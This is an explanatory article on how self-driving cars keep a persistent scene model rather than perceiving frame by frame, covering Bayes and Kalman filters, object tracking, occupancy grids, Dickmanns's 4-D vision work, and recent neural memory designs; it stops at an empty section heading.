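# World Models and Frame-by-Frame Perception in Self-Driving Cars: How Persistent State Changes What Sensors Must Deliver

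## What is a world model in a self-driving car, and how does it differ from frame-by-frame perception?

A self-driving car's software needs an estimate of what surrounds the car: where the road runs, which parts of it are free, who else is on it and how they are moving. Frame-by-frame perception computes that estimate from scratch with every new set of sensor readings. The alternative is to keep the estimate from one moment to the next and correct it as readings come in. Roboticists have long called this running estimate a world model. In machine learning, the term also refers to a neural network that predicts or generates possible futures, and most company announcements about "world models" in 2025 and 2026 concern such networks.

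Choosing between a world model and frame-by-frame perception affects hardware as well as software, because a car that keeps information from earlier frames may be able to manage with different sensors from one that processes each frame separately.

### Sensors and the driving cycle

Cameras record colour and texture, which make lane markings, signs and brake lights visible. They typically take 20 to 60 frames a second, according to the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it. Lidar emits short laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance, angle and velocity. It measures only velocity towards or away from the sensor, so a person crossing straight in front of the car barely registers as moving.

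Viktor and Kiss (2026), in *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, compared 40 primary studies and concluded that no single sensor type copes with all conditions. Cameras work less well in poor light and bad weather, lidar loses signal in rain and fog, and radar keeps working in both but gives a coarser picture. None of the three can be relied on to detect what is behind a parked van.

A self-driving car's software repeats a loop many times a second. Sensors deliver new readings, perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where other road users will go next, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

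Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe, was an early car that laid these stages out explicitly. It won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a driverless-car contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes perception software that passed a "composite model of the world" to the rest of the system. The model contained a map of static obstacles, a list of moving vehicles, and the car's own position relative to the road. One planning layer used it to choose streets, another decided on lane changes and whose turn it was at a junction, and a third generated candidate paths and selected the best.

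Many newer systems blur these stages. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Wang Liang, chief research architect at Baidu's self-driving business, criticizes separate modules for perception, prediction and planning because they let errors compound. But a single network that maps sensor readings straight to motion still runs in cycles, and its designers must decide what it carries over from one cycle to the next.

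### From one frame to a stored map

A frame is the sensor data from one perception cycle, such as one set of camera images or one lidar sweep. Write F(t) for the frame at time t, and S(t) for the software's estimate of the scene. There are then three basic ways to compute the estimate:

- from one frame: S(t) = f(F(t))
- from a short window: S(t) = f(F(t), F(t−1), …, F(t−k))
- from a persistent state: S(t) = f(S(t−1), F(t), m(t)), where m(t) is the car's own movement since the last cycle

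Frame-by-frame perception keeps no information from earlier frames. The software can recognise a cyclist and may guess a heading from the way the bicycle points, but it cannot measure the cyclist's speed from a single camera image.

A window of several frames fixes that, because software can compare positions across them. Research on neural networks for driving often uses such a window. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) defines the basic task as a function that takes the current and several previous sets of images and lidar points and returns the next scene and the car's own next movement. If the window includes k previous frames, whatever happened k+1 frames ago has no effect on the output.

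Persistent state is information about the scene that the system keeps and revises. Each estimate is an input to the next, so a sighting from a minute ago can still matter without the car needing to store old images. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, built vision systems on this principle from the 1980s on. His software had to process only the latest image. As Dickmanns (1993) explains in *The 4-D Approach to Visual Control of Autonomous Systems*, it predicted where the edges of each known object should appear in the next image, measured the error, and used it to correct the object's estimated position and velocity.

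A persistent state keeps only the conclusions the software drew from past frames, not the data that a window would keep. The state therefore takes little memory, but the software cannot re-examine a frame it misread.

A self-driving car can measure velocity directly with a sensor or estimate it from remembered observations. Dickmanns's cameras did not measure velocity, so the running estimate supplied it. The Boss team also kept a running estimate but relied mostly on lidar and radar. Urmson and colleagues attributed this partly to the team's skills and partly to a belief that direct measurements of range and velocity were more useful than richer but harder-to-interpret camera data.

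The longest memory in common use is a high-definition map stored from earlier drives. It holds lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, but it may be months old and doesn't show a van that parked this morning. Feng and colleagues list these maps alongside cameras, lidar and radar as inputs to a driving model.

Real cars combine frame-by-frame perception with a world model. A detector that works on single frames can feed a list of remembered objects, and the planner can use both that list and a stored map. The term "frame-by-frame" therefore describes a component more often than a whole car.

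### Two meanings of "world model"

In robotics, "world model" refers to a running estimate of the surroundings. Dickmanns's 1993 diagram includes an "internally represented world", which the software keeps matched to the real one by feeding back prediction errors. *Tartan Racing*, the Boss team's technical paper, covers tracking moving obstacles and detecting static ones under the heading "Perception & World Modeling".

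The other meaning comes from machine learning. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a three-part agent for simple video games. A vision network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, z. A memory network with an internal state, h, took z and the agent's latest action and predicted a probability distribution for the next z. A small controller, with 867 parameters in the car-racing game, chose the action. Because the memory network predicted the next z, it could also run on its own output to produce an imaginary game. The researchers trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside such a game, then moved it to the real one. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces later work from there to Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience, and to Genie, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments.

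The racing game is also a small test of memory. When the controller received only z, which describes the current image, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored an average of 632 over 100 trials. A larger controller with the same input scored 788. A controller given both z and h, the carried-over state, scored 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. This is decent evidence that a carried-over state helps a car take corners, but the game has no traffic, so it doesn't test whether that state helps with hidden pedestrians.

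Running estimates and generative networks both hold a state and push it forward in time. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* covers both with one definition, an AI system that maintains a representation of an environment in order to predict how it may change. Real sensor readings correct the running estimate many times a second, whereas a generative network used as a simulator can produce any plausible future. Engineers may want a simulator to invent a cyclist, but an invented cyclist in the running estimate makes the car brake unnecessarily.

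Companies mostly use the term "world model" for simulators. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator for its robotaxis (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3 and produces synthetic camera images and matching lidar data, including scenes the fleet could hardly collect on the road, such as a tornado or an elephant in the street. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different action to see how it would have gone. Waymo uses the simulator to train and test its driving software, not to infer what is hidden behind a van while a car is on the road.

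Wayve, a British company, uses the term similarly. Its technical report *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a model that generates multi-camera video of British, American and German streets for simulation. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the successor is meant for evaluating Wayve's driving AI. Baidu's Wang calls his company's Apollo World an "examiner" of driverless cars. Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the robotaxi firm Pony.ai, wrote in KrASIA that a world model should be a training system, not just a simulator, but he too kept it separate from the model on board the car.

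Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses "world model" more broadly, for the large network behind the company's driver, its simulator and the software that grades its driving. A smaller version with the same structure runs in the car. One component of that version combines camera, lidar and radar inputs "over time" and outputs objects and other scene information, which is close to the roboticists' meaning. Waymo does not specify whether "over time" refers to a fixed window or to a state carried forward indefinitely. NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo already have large generative simulators, but *World Modeling for Physical AI*, a researcher's overview by kashyap7x, treats using a generative model's internal state to control a vehicle on the road as future work.

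"Scene model" is a less confusing name for the car's running estimate of the objects, free space and road around it, and "generative world model" for a network that produces possible futures or synthetic sensor data.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second. A pedestrian ahead is walking towards the road at 1.4 metres a second when a parked van hides them for one second. In that time the car covers 10 metres, and even a slow camera takes 20 frames with no pedestrian in them.

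The table lists what the estimate contains for each of four systems on its own. The window in the second row is half a second long.

| What the system keeps | 0.2 s into the gap | 0.8 s into the gap | When the pedestrian reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A van, no pedestrian | A van, no pedestrian | A new pedestrian of unknown walking speed |
| The last half-second of frames | A van, and possibly a pedestrian, since earlier sightings are still in the window | A van, no pedestrian | A new pedestrian, with a speed once a few more frames arrive |
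| A state carried forward | A van, and a pedestrian about 0.3 m further on | A van, and a pedestrian about 1.1 m further on, with more uncertainty | The same pedestrian, with a known speed and direction |
| A stored map | Kerb, lanes, any marked crossing | The same | The same |

A car without memory could slow down beside every van that might hide someone, but it cannot distinguish a van that someone has just walked behind from a van with nobody near it, so it has to treat both the same way. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, Sathyam and Li (2025), both at the robotaxi company Zoox, list reasoning about object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight, among the abilities that perception needs beyond the present instant.

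The pedestrian's remembered position is a prediction, though, and it can be wrong. If the speed estimate was off by 0.3 metres a second, the predicted position is off by 0.3 metres at the end of the gap. If the pedestrian stopped as soon as the van hid them, the error is 1.4 metres, and if they turned round and walked back, it is 2.8 metres.

This suggests that memory changes what a car needs from its sensors. Without memory, the car needs each frame to show everything that matters, which even a higher-resolution camera can't do when a van blocks its view. If the car instead keeps a running estimate of its surroundings, it needs readings that are frequent and good enough to keep that estimate accurate. This would relax some demands on sensors and add others, but evidence is needed to show whether the claim holds.

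*Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles* (Dickmanns, 2024) describes two Mercedes saloons that drove themselves in normal three-lane motorway traffic near Paris in 1994, at up to 130 km/h, while perceiving up to ten vehicles nearby. Their vision system completed a cycle every 80 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h moves almost 3 metres. A later version turned its cameras in quick jumps of about 20 degrees, which blurred the images so badly that the software had to rely on prediction alone until the view settled. These are the builder's own recollections, and motorway traffic is unusually orderly, but they show that a car can keep driving when its cameras briefly provide no usable images.

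According to the 1993 paper, prediction can bridge short periods with no measurements, but too few measurements over a longer period make parts of the estimate drift. Prediction stays reliable for less time with a pedestrian, who may change speed or direction within a second, than with an object floating in a cabin, which keeps moving as it was. In May 1993 Dickmanns's group used computers on the ground to control a robot arm aboard the space shuttle Columbia and caught a free-floating object, despite a 5.8-second delay in the visual feedback.

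Memory also cannot help the car detect an object it has not yet seen. Dickmanns distinguished sharply between following a known object and discovering a new one, and his method was efficient only for following. If the pedestrian was already behind the van when the car turned into the street, the car has no earlier record of the pedestrian, so its scene model, like the single frame, contains the van but not the pedestrian.

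## How is the scene model updated when new sensor data arrive?

A car that tracks a pedestrian hidden behind a van predicts where that pedestrian should be. When the pedestrian reappears, the new sensor reading rarely matches the prediction exactly. Most methods for combining the two are versions of the Bayes filter, which in each cycle predicts the state of the scene and then corrects that prediction with the new reading.

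### Predict and correct

A Bayes filter keeps a probability for every state the scene might be in, not just a single best guess. Write x(t) for the state at time t, z(t) for the sensor reading, m(t), as before, for the car's own movement, and b for the stored probabilities, or belief. The two steps are then:

- predict: b*(x(t)) = Σ P(x(t) | x(t−1), m(t)) · b(x(t−1)), where the sum runs over every possible x(t−1)
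- correct: b(x(t)) = η · P(z(t) | x(t)) · b*(x(t))

The first step carries the old probabilities forward according to how things usually move. The second multiplies each state's probability by the chance of getting this reading if that state were the true one. The factor η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the scene model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a pedestrian being on the kerb and 0.3 to their being in the road, and one in five people on the kerb steps off within the next half-second. The predicted probabilities are then 0.56 for the kerb and 0.44 for the road. The detector then reports someone in the road. If it gives that report 80% of the time when the person is in the road and 10% of the time when they are still on the kerb, the correction step weights the road by 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.352 and the kerb by 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056. Dividing 0.352 by the sum of the two weights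 raises the probability that the pedestrian is in the road to about 0.86.

The filter can discard old frames because it assumes the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. It also assumes the errors in successive readings are unrelated, which is often untrue of real sensors. A reflection that causes a detection error in one frame will probably cause the same error in the next, and a filter that treats the two as independent evidence becomes overconfident.

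If motion and measurement are linear and the errors follow a bell curve, the Bayes filter can store a mean and a variance for each quantity instead of a probability for every state. This version is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960.

Take a car driving at 20 metres a second behind another that is doing 10. The last estimate put the gap at 51 metres. In a tenth of a second the car behind covers 2 metres and the car in front covers 1, so the predicted gap is 50 metres. Say this prediction has a variance of 4, which means a typical error of 2 metres. A sensor then measures 48 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter first computes the gain, K, which is the fraction of the disagreement that it will accept:

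- gain: K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
- new estimate: 50 + 0.8 × (48 − 50) = 48.4 metres
- new variance: (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The estimate moves most of the way to the measurement because the measurement was more accurate than the prediction. With a poor sensor whose variance was 16, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 49.6 metres. In the original case, the new variance of 0.8 is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the sensor.

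This improvement accumulates over successive cycles, then levels off. Suppose the other car's unpredictable braking and accelerating adds 0.5 to the variance in each cycle. With a sensor of variance 1, the variance after each correction settles at 0.5, half that of a single reading. With a worse sensor, of variance 2, it settles at about 0.78, which is still better than a single reading from the better sensor. So a car with memory can use a noisier sensor, provided the errors are independent and the motion model is about right. The advantage shrinks if the other car moves less predictably.

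A Kalman filter can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures. If the car in front is slower than the filter's estimate, it will also be closer than predicted, so errors in speed and distance tend to occur together. The filter stores this correlation as a covariance. With a covariance of 2 in the example, the gain for speed is 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, and the 2-metre shortfall in distance raises the estimated closing speed by 0.8 metres a second. Dickmanns's system estimated velocity from camera images in this way.

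### Keeping track of many objects

The example had one car and one measurement, but on a busy street the detector may return forty boxes per image, with no labels to link them to the boxes in the previous image. The usual solution is tracking by detection. A detector finds objects in each frame separately, and a second program links those detections into tracks, the stored records of individual objects. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, described this as the dominant approach and as widely adopted in self-driving systems. In each frame, the tracker has to:

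1. predict where every tracked object should now appear, usually with one Kalman filter per track
2. decide which new detection belongs to which track, a step known as data association
3. correct each matched track with its detection
4. start a provisional record for any detection that matches no track
5. delete tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

For data association, trackers most often measure how much a predicted box and a detected box overlap. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. For two boxes of equal size, each 100 pixels wide, this ratio is 0.67 if one sits 20 pixels to the side of the other and 0.25 if the offset is 60 pixels. Trackers predict each box's new position before matching because a fast-moving object's new box might barely overlap its old one.

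Matching each track to its best detection in turn can go wrong when objects are close together. Suppose track A overlaps detection 1 by 0.6 and detection 2 by 0.5, while track B overlaps detection 1 by 0.5 and detection 2 hardly at all. If the tracker matches A to detection 1 for its 0.6 overlap, B has no good match left. Matching A to detection 2 and B to detection 1 gives a higher total overlap, 1.0. Trackers therefore choose all the matches together, typically with the Hungarian algorithm.

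A wrong match does more damage than ordinary measurement noise. If the tracker assigns a cyclist's detection to a nearby pedestrian's track, the Kalman filter will adjust the pedestrian's position and speed using data about the cyclist, and the next prediction will be wrong too. Trackers reduce this risk by rejecting implausible matches. In the earlier example, the prediction and sensor variances add up to 5, so the measurement and prediction typically differ by about 2.2 metres. A measurement 2 metres from the prediction is therefore plausible, but one 10 metres away almost certainly comes from a different object.

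Two thresholds govern when tracks begin and end. The hit count is the number of consecutive detections needed before the tracker accepts a new track, which filters out false detections. The reserved age is the number of consecutive missed frames after which the tracker deletes a track, which keeps an occasional missed detection from deleting a real object's track. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends 0.2 seconds for the hit count and 2 seconds for the reserved age, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

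With these settings, the tracker takes ten times as long to drop an object as to confirm one. At 36 km/h, the car travels 2 metres before the tracker confirms a new object and 20 metres before it drops one that has vanished. The right reserved age depends on how predictably the object moves and how reliably the sensor detects it.

The hit count makes the tracker sensitive to detector quality, because every miss before a track is confirmed restarts the count. With a perfect detector, the tracker confirms an object in 6 frames. If the detector misses the object in one frame out of ten, at random, a run of six consecutive detections takes about 9 frames on average. If it misses three out of ten, the average is 25 frames, or 0.8 seconds. Once the track is confirmed, memory makes up for missed detections.

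### Mapping free and occupied space

Tracks work well for objects that a detector can recognise. A heap of gravel, a fallen branch or a wall may have no useful class or velocity, but the car still has to avoid it. An occupancy grid handles such obstacles by dividing the ground into small cells and storing the probability that each is occupied.

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed occupancy grids at Carnegie Mellon University because their cheap sonar sensor could not pinpoint the direction of an echo. The sensor was a rangefinder that Polaroid had designed for focusing cameras. It measured distance to about 1%, but its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo from 5 metres away could have come from anywhere along an arc about 2.6 metres long. They therefore "mapped locations rather than objects", as Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* describes it, without trying to recognise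 objects in the data.

In *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, Moravec and Elfes (1984) treated each echo as two pieces of evidence. The space between the sensor and the echo was probably empty, and something lay somewhere on an arc at the echo's distance. They stored the two kinds of evidence in separate arrays of cells. When one reading showed that part of another reading's arc was empty, the program lowered the probability of an obstacle there and raised it along the rest of the arc. As the robot moved and its 24 sensors fired from different places, the possible locations of each obstacle narrowed.

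From a few hundred readings, the program computed a map of about 93 square metres in less than a second, locating objects to within 30 centimetres. A robot called Neptune used such maps to cross a cluttered laboratory 9 metres long with under a minute of computer time. The laboratory's fastest stereo-camera program needed 30 to 60 seconds per metre. This is good evidence that accumulated readings can make up for a sensor's poor angular resolution, although the robot stopped about every metre to take readings and the room didn't change.

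Later grids use a simpler calculation. Each cell stores its log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is occupied. Multiplying probabilities in the Bayes filter then becomes addition. If a cell starts at a probability of 0.5, its log-odds start at 0, and each reading adds its own log-odds to the total. For example, if a hit alone implies a 0.7 probability that the cell is occupied and an empty reading alone implies 0.4, a hit adds 0.847 and an empty reading subtracts 0.405.

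| Readings of the cell | Log-odds | Probability that it is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 hits | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| 3 hits, then 6 empty | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 3 hits, then 7 empty | −0.30 | 0.43 |
| 30 hits | 25.42 | Almost 1 |
| 30 hits, then 62 empty | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 30 hits, then 63 empty | −0.13 | 0.47 |

Three hits raise the cell's occupancy probability from 0.5 to about 0.93, and seven empty readings bring it back below 0.5. After thirty hits, it takes 63 empty readings. If a lidar sweeps ten times a second, a car that waits three seconds at a red light produces thirty hits in each cell it covers. After the car drives off, the grid would still show an obstacle there for about six seconds.

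The problem lies in the filter's assumptions, which lecture slides from the University of Washington list as independent cells, a known robot position and a static map. Because the filter assumes that nothing moves between readings, it has no prediction step and does not become less certain as time passes. After thirty hits, it puts the odds of an obstacle at about 100 billion to one. No lidar can justify that confidence, especially since repeated readings of the same surface share many of their errors.

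Implementations therefore cap the log-odds. If the cap corresponds to a probability of 0.97, nine empty readings will clear a cell, however long it was occupied. Another remedy is to restore the prediction step and move every cell a little towards a probability of 0.5 in each cycle. Either way, the grid loses some past evidence, and a wall that has been out of view for a while may fade along with the car that drove off. *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots* (Moravec, 1988) suggested extending grids in time to detect and track moving objects. Many cars instead keep a grid for static obstacles and tracks for road users, much as Boss did in 2007.

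### Correcting for the car's own movement

Each sensor measures positions relative to the car, and the car moves between frames, so the software has to express old and new positions in the same coordinates before comparing them. If a stationary object was at position p relative to the car, and the car has since moved by displacement d and turned by angle θ, the object's new relative position is p′ = R(−θ)(p − d), where R(−θ) is a rotation by θ in the direction opposite to the car's turn.

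Without correction for its own motion, a car travelling at 20 metres a second would register a parked van as 2 metres closer after a tenth of a second, and therefore as approaching at 20 metres a second. In a grid with 20-centimetre cells, the van's rear would shift ten cells and leave a smear. Turning matters at least as much. If the software misses a 2-degree turn, it places an object 50 metres away about 1.7 metres to one side, which is enough to put a parked vehicle in the car's lane.

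Wheel sensors and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rate of turn, provide most of this information. Dickmanns, in *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, explains why he combined inertial sensors with cameras. Inertial measurements arrive with almost no delay and include disturbances such as bumps, which a theoretical model of the car cannot predict. But small errors add up as the software integrates the measurements, so the estimated position drifts. Cameras are slower but can correct the drift by observing stationary objects.

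Building the scene model thus requires the car's location, which the model can itself help to find. Moravec and Elfes wrote a program to find the shift and rotation that best aligned two sonar maps. It was accurate to about 15 centimetres and 3 degrees, but their robot, Neptune, did not yet use it and relied on dead reckoning, adding up its own movements. Any error in the car's estimated motion affects all remembered objects in the same direction, so averaging over many objects does not remove it. Timing and calibration errors can have a similar effect.

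### Dickmanns's 4-D approach

In the 1980s, the main obstacle to driving by camera was computing power. An image had roughly 100,000 pixels. In *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision*, Dickmanns and Graefe (1988) cite an estimate that dividing an image into meaningful regions took about 1,000 operations per pixel. To process each image before the next one arrived 17 milliseconds later, a computer would have needed to perform about 6 billion operations a second. Each Intel 8086 processor in their system could execute less than a million instructions a second.

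They solved this by using the running estimate to decide which pixels to process. For each known object, the software stored a three-dimensional shape and equations for its motion, and it searched each image only near where it predicted the object's edges would be. The "4-D" in the name stands for three dimensions of space plus time. *Object Recognition and Real-Time Relative State Estimation Under Egomotion* (Dickmanns, 1987) already called the result a "spatio-temporal world model".

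The Kalman filter used a Jacobian matrix to convert the errors in these predictions from pixels into metres, so that it could make corrections. The matrix listed how far each edge would shift in the image if the object were slightly closer, further to the side or turned.

As a simplified example, suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide then appears 36 pixels wide at 50 metres and 37.5 pixels wide at 48 metres. If the software predicts that the car is 50 metres away but measures its width as 37.5 pixels, it can infer that the car is about 2 metres closer than predicted. The software corrects its prediction rather than working out the distance from the image alone, but it needs to know the car's width, and a one-pixel measurement error shifts the result by about 1.4 metres.

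Dickmanns later estimated that feeding predictions back into image processing had made it ten to a hundred times more efficient. In an early test of the method, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the software searched less than 1% of each image and needed only two 8-bit microprocessors. To follow the edge of a road, it searched along five short lines in a window of 2,016 pixels, 3% of the image, which took one 8086 processor less than 33 milliseconds.

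Persistent state reduces the work per image but makes it important to have images often. Most features move only one or two pixels between consecutive images, so a system that processes every image can search a tiny area. If it falls behind, objects move further between processed images, so the search areas grow and each image takes longer to process. Dickmanns and Graefe concluded that a fast algorithm with occasional errors may be better than a slower, more accurate one, since a missed edge usually reappears within a few images.

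In August 1987 the group's five-tonne van, VaMoRs, reached its top speed of 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway. It drove the full route of more than 20 kilometres several times in both directions, and the safety driver never had to intervene. *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002) reports that this persuaded the organisers of Prometheus, a European research programme, to adopt computer vision and drop their plan to steer cars along buried wires.

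The two Mercedes saloons that drove near Paris in 1994 used the same principle in traffic. One of them, VaMP, processed images of just 320 by 240 pixels and tracked vehicles up to about 100 metres ahead and behind. It determined when a lane change was safe, but a human had to approve each one. In 1995, with faster processors, it travelled about 1,600 kilometres to Odense, Denmark, driving about 95% of the distance automatically and reaching 180 km/h.

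These results are strong evidence that persistent state can reduce the processing of sensor data, but weaker evidence that it reduces the need for sensors, because the cameras still recorded complete images and the software ignored most of each one. Persistent state also did not reduce the processing needed to find new objects. To find them, the software had to look for groups of edges that belonged to no known object, and it accepted a group as an object only after the group had remained stable for several frames, much like a modern hit count.

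On the Odense trip, vehicles that cut in close ahead caused problems because the cameras' field of view was too narrow to pick them up early, and because the distance estimate from a single camera took too long to settle. The group responded by adding two wide-angle cameras, whose views overlapped in the middle, and a high-resolution colour camera. The colour camera was also meant to help at roadworks, where the black-and-white system could not cope with yellow lane markings painted over white ones.

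Before changing lanes, a car has to know whether another vehicle is alongside. Dickmanns lists two ways to check. VITA-2, Daimler-Benz's twin of VaMP, carried pairs of sideways-facing cameras. The alternative was to replace the side cameras with memory, by keeping track of vehicles after they left the rear cameras' view until they entered the front cameras' view. He notes that this worked for only one neighbouring lane.

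Carmakers did not think the vision systems of the mid-1990s were reliable enough in varied light and weather to sell, so they chose radar for their first adaptive cruise control systems, which keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In 2024, Dickmanns acknowledged that few other groups had adopted his approach. He still considered it more efficient than neural networks that process several images at once, which he said have to process more data and respond later.

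## How do neural networks carry a scene from one moment to the next, and how much does it help?

With a Kalman filter or an occupancy grid, engineers decide what the software stores and write the rules for updating it. Many newer systems leave both to a neural network, which learns from recorded drives what to keep and when to replace it. In 2021 Tesla gave an unusually detailed account of why it switched.

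### Why Tesla stopped relying on single images

At Tesla's AI Day, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's Autopilot vision team, described how its perception software had developed over about four years. The first networks each processed one camera image. This was enough for motorway driving, where the car only had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front, but not for Smart Summon, a feature that drives an empty car across a car park to its owner.

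The software needed a map of the kerbs to cross a car park. A network detected kerbs in each image, and hand-written code called the Occupancy Tracker projected them onto the ground and joined them up across cameras and over time. Kerbs that looked right in the images were wrong on the map because the projection needs an accurate distance for every pixel. With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, an angular error of a tenth of a degree shifts a kerb that is 30 metres away by about a metre. Karpathy added that tuning the tracker's many settings by hand was extremely complicated.

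Tesla then fed all eight cameras into one network that produced a top-down map directly. This helped with large vehicles that no single camera could capture whole. But because the network still processed each instant separately, it could not distinguish a parked car from a moving one, keep track of a car that had just gone out of sight, or use a road marking from 50 metres back.

The next version added a feature queue. Features are the arrays of numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its final output. Tesla's queue stored them together with the car's own speed and acceleration, and it followed two rules for adding entries:

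- by time, with a new entry about every 27 milliseconds, which matches cameras running at roughly 36 frames a second
- by distance, with a new entry each time the car had travelled a set distance.

The timed entries help when another vehicle briefly blocks the view, and the distance entries help at red lights. If the timed part held 100 entries, it would span 2.7 seconds, so after three seconds at a red light it would have lost everything from before the car stopped, including the arrows painted on the approach to the junction. A stationary car adds no distance entries, so the arrows stay in the queue however long the light is red.

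Another part of the network, the video module, combined the stored features with the current ones. Karpathy's team tried several types and singled out a spatial recurrent network. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each step to the next. Tesla arranged this state as a grid representing the ground and used the car's speed and acceleration to track its position on the grid. The network updated only the cells that were near the car and in view. If a lorry blocked the view of a stretch of road, the network could leave the cells for that stretch unchanged and rewrite them after the lorry had gone.

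This resembles Moravec and Elfes's occupancy grid, but each cell holds learned features instead of a probability, and the network learns the update rule.

Tesla showed a clip in which a passing car briefly hid two others. The video network kept track of the hidden cars, while the single-frame networks dropped them and placed them badly when they were partly visible. Karpathy also said that the video network's velocity estimates closely followed those from radar. Tesla chose the clips for an event that was partly a recruiting pitch, and it gave no error rates. The clips show that a learned memory can keep track of hidden cars, but not how often it succeeds.

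### What the networks store

Most published designs start by converting camera images into a top-down grid of features, often called a bird's-eye view. Some networks then shift and rotate a fixed number of past grids to match the car's current position, and stack them. Lang, Savaliya and colleagues (2026) point out in *PredMapNet* that the memory and computation needed for stacking grow with the number of frames, which limits it to short histories. Recurrent networks instead carry over a single grid from the previous cycle and align it.

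BEVFormer, a camera-based detector from 2022, made the recurrent grid popular. In each cycle, it aligns the previous grid with the car's new position. Each cell of the new grid then gathers information from a few places in the previous grid and in the current images, and the network learns which places to read. The new grid becomes the previous grid in the next cycle.

Alignment corrects for the car's own movement but not for that of other road users. If frames are half a second apart, a van doing 10 metres a second moves 5 metres between them. Its features from the earlier frame then lie 5 metres behind it, and the network has to learn to find them there.

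StreamPETR, from 2023, carries objects from frame to frame instead of a grid. It represents each possible object as a query, a list of numbers linked to a position in space. The network compares the queries with the image features and converts each query into a box with a size, heading, class and confidence score. It then keeps the queries with the highest confidence scores, corrects their positions for the car's movement, and uses them in the next frame alongside fresh queries for detecting new objects.

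*ForeSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this method with forecasts. Its network keeps 128 queries from each of the last four frames, which cover about two seconds because the labelled frames are half a second apart. With each query, it stores predictions of where the object will be over the next six seconds. When a new frame arrives, the network looks up the prediction for the present moment and starts its search there. For a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second, that is 2.5 metres beyond the last sighting. A query carried over from the last frame can directly become an object's box in the new one, so the design has no separate data-association step.

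Queries also take little memory. With 256 numbers per query, four frames of current objects take about 131,000 numbers, while a detailed three-dimensional grid for one frame can need millions. But queries, like a list of tracks, leave out any obstacle that the network never recognised as an object.

A grid can also be fixed to the ground instead of to the car. Leng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory*, built a network called ST-Occ that keeps one shared memory for an entire 20-second drive. The space around the car is divided into small blocks, or voxels. For each one, the memory holds 80 learned features, 18 class probabilities, two numbers for motion and one for uncertainty. In each cycle, ST-Occ:

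1. reads the part of the memory around the car's current position
2. adjusts where it reads for voxels that appear to be moving
3. computes a weight u between 0 and 1 from the stored class probabilities, the stored uncertainty and the similarity between old and new features
4. combines the two sources, roughly as (1 − u) × current + u × memory
5. writes the result back.

The weight on the current frame, 1 − u, does the same job as the Kalman gain, but ST-Occ learns from examples how to set it.

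A shared memory stores most places only once, because the car's surroundings overlap from one frame to the next. Over 20 seconds, it averages 4.25 times the size of a single frame's grid, whereas a queue storing two frames a second would hold 40 grids. When Leng and colleagues compared designs with the same number of past frames, combining old and new information took 24 milliseconds with the shared memory and 84 milliseconds with stacking the frames.

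The shared memory depends heavily on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. ST-Occ took these from the dataset, so its published results do not reflect the localisation errors a car would make on the road.

Two designs from 2026 compress the past much further. *MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model, from the carmaker Li Auto and two universities, that plans a path and can also answer questions about the scene in words. It stores 128 tokens, each a list of 2,048 numbers, for each of the last two frames. The software calculates how far the car has travelled and turned since each frame, converts that into another list of numbers and adds it to the tokens. Because it doesn't move the tokens around a grid, the network must learn what the movement implies. The network writes new tokens after reading the old ones, so some information can last longer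 than two frames.

*DREAM* (Mandalika and Nambiar, 2026) drops location from its memory altogether. Its network labels the points in a lidar scan as road, car, person and so on. It averages each scan's features into a list of 512 numbers and keeps the last 64 lists as a scene memory. A second store, the error memory, holds 32 lists from regions where the network had low confidence. For each new scan, the network retrieves the most similar list from each store, then adds the one from the scene memory to its current features and subtracts the one from the error memory.

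At two scans a second, the 64 lists in DREAM's memory cover 32 seconds, much longer than the history in ForeSight. But averaging removes all positions, so there is nothing to align. The memory may help the network recognise a type of street or a recurring difficulty, but it can't record that a pedestrian walked behind a particular van, so it isn't a scene model in the sense used here.

### What happens when researchers remove the memory

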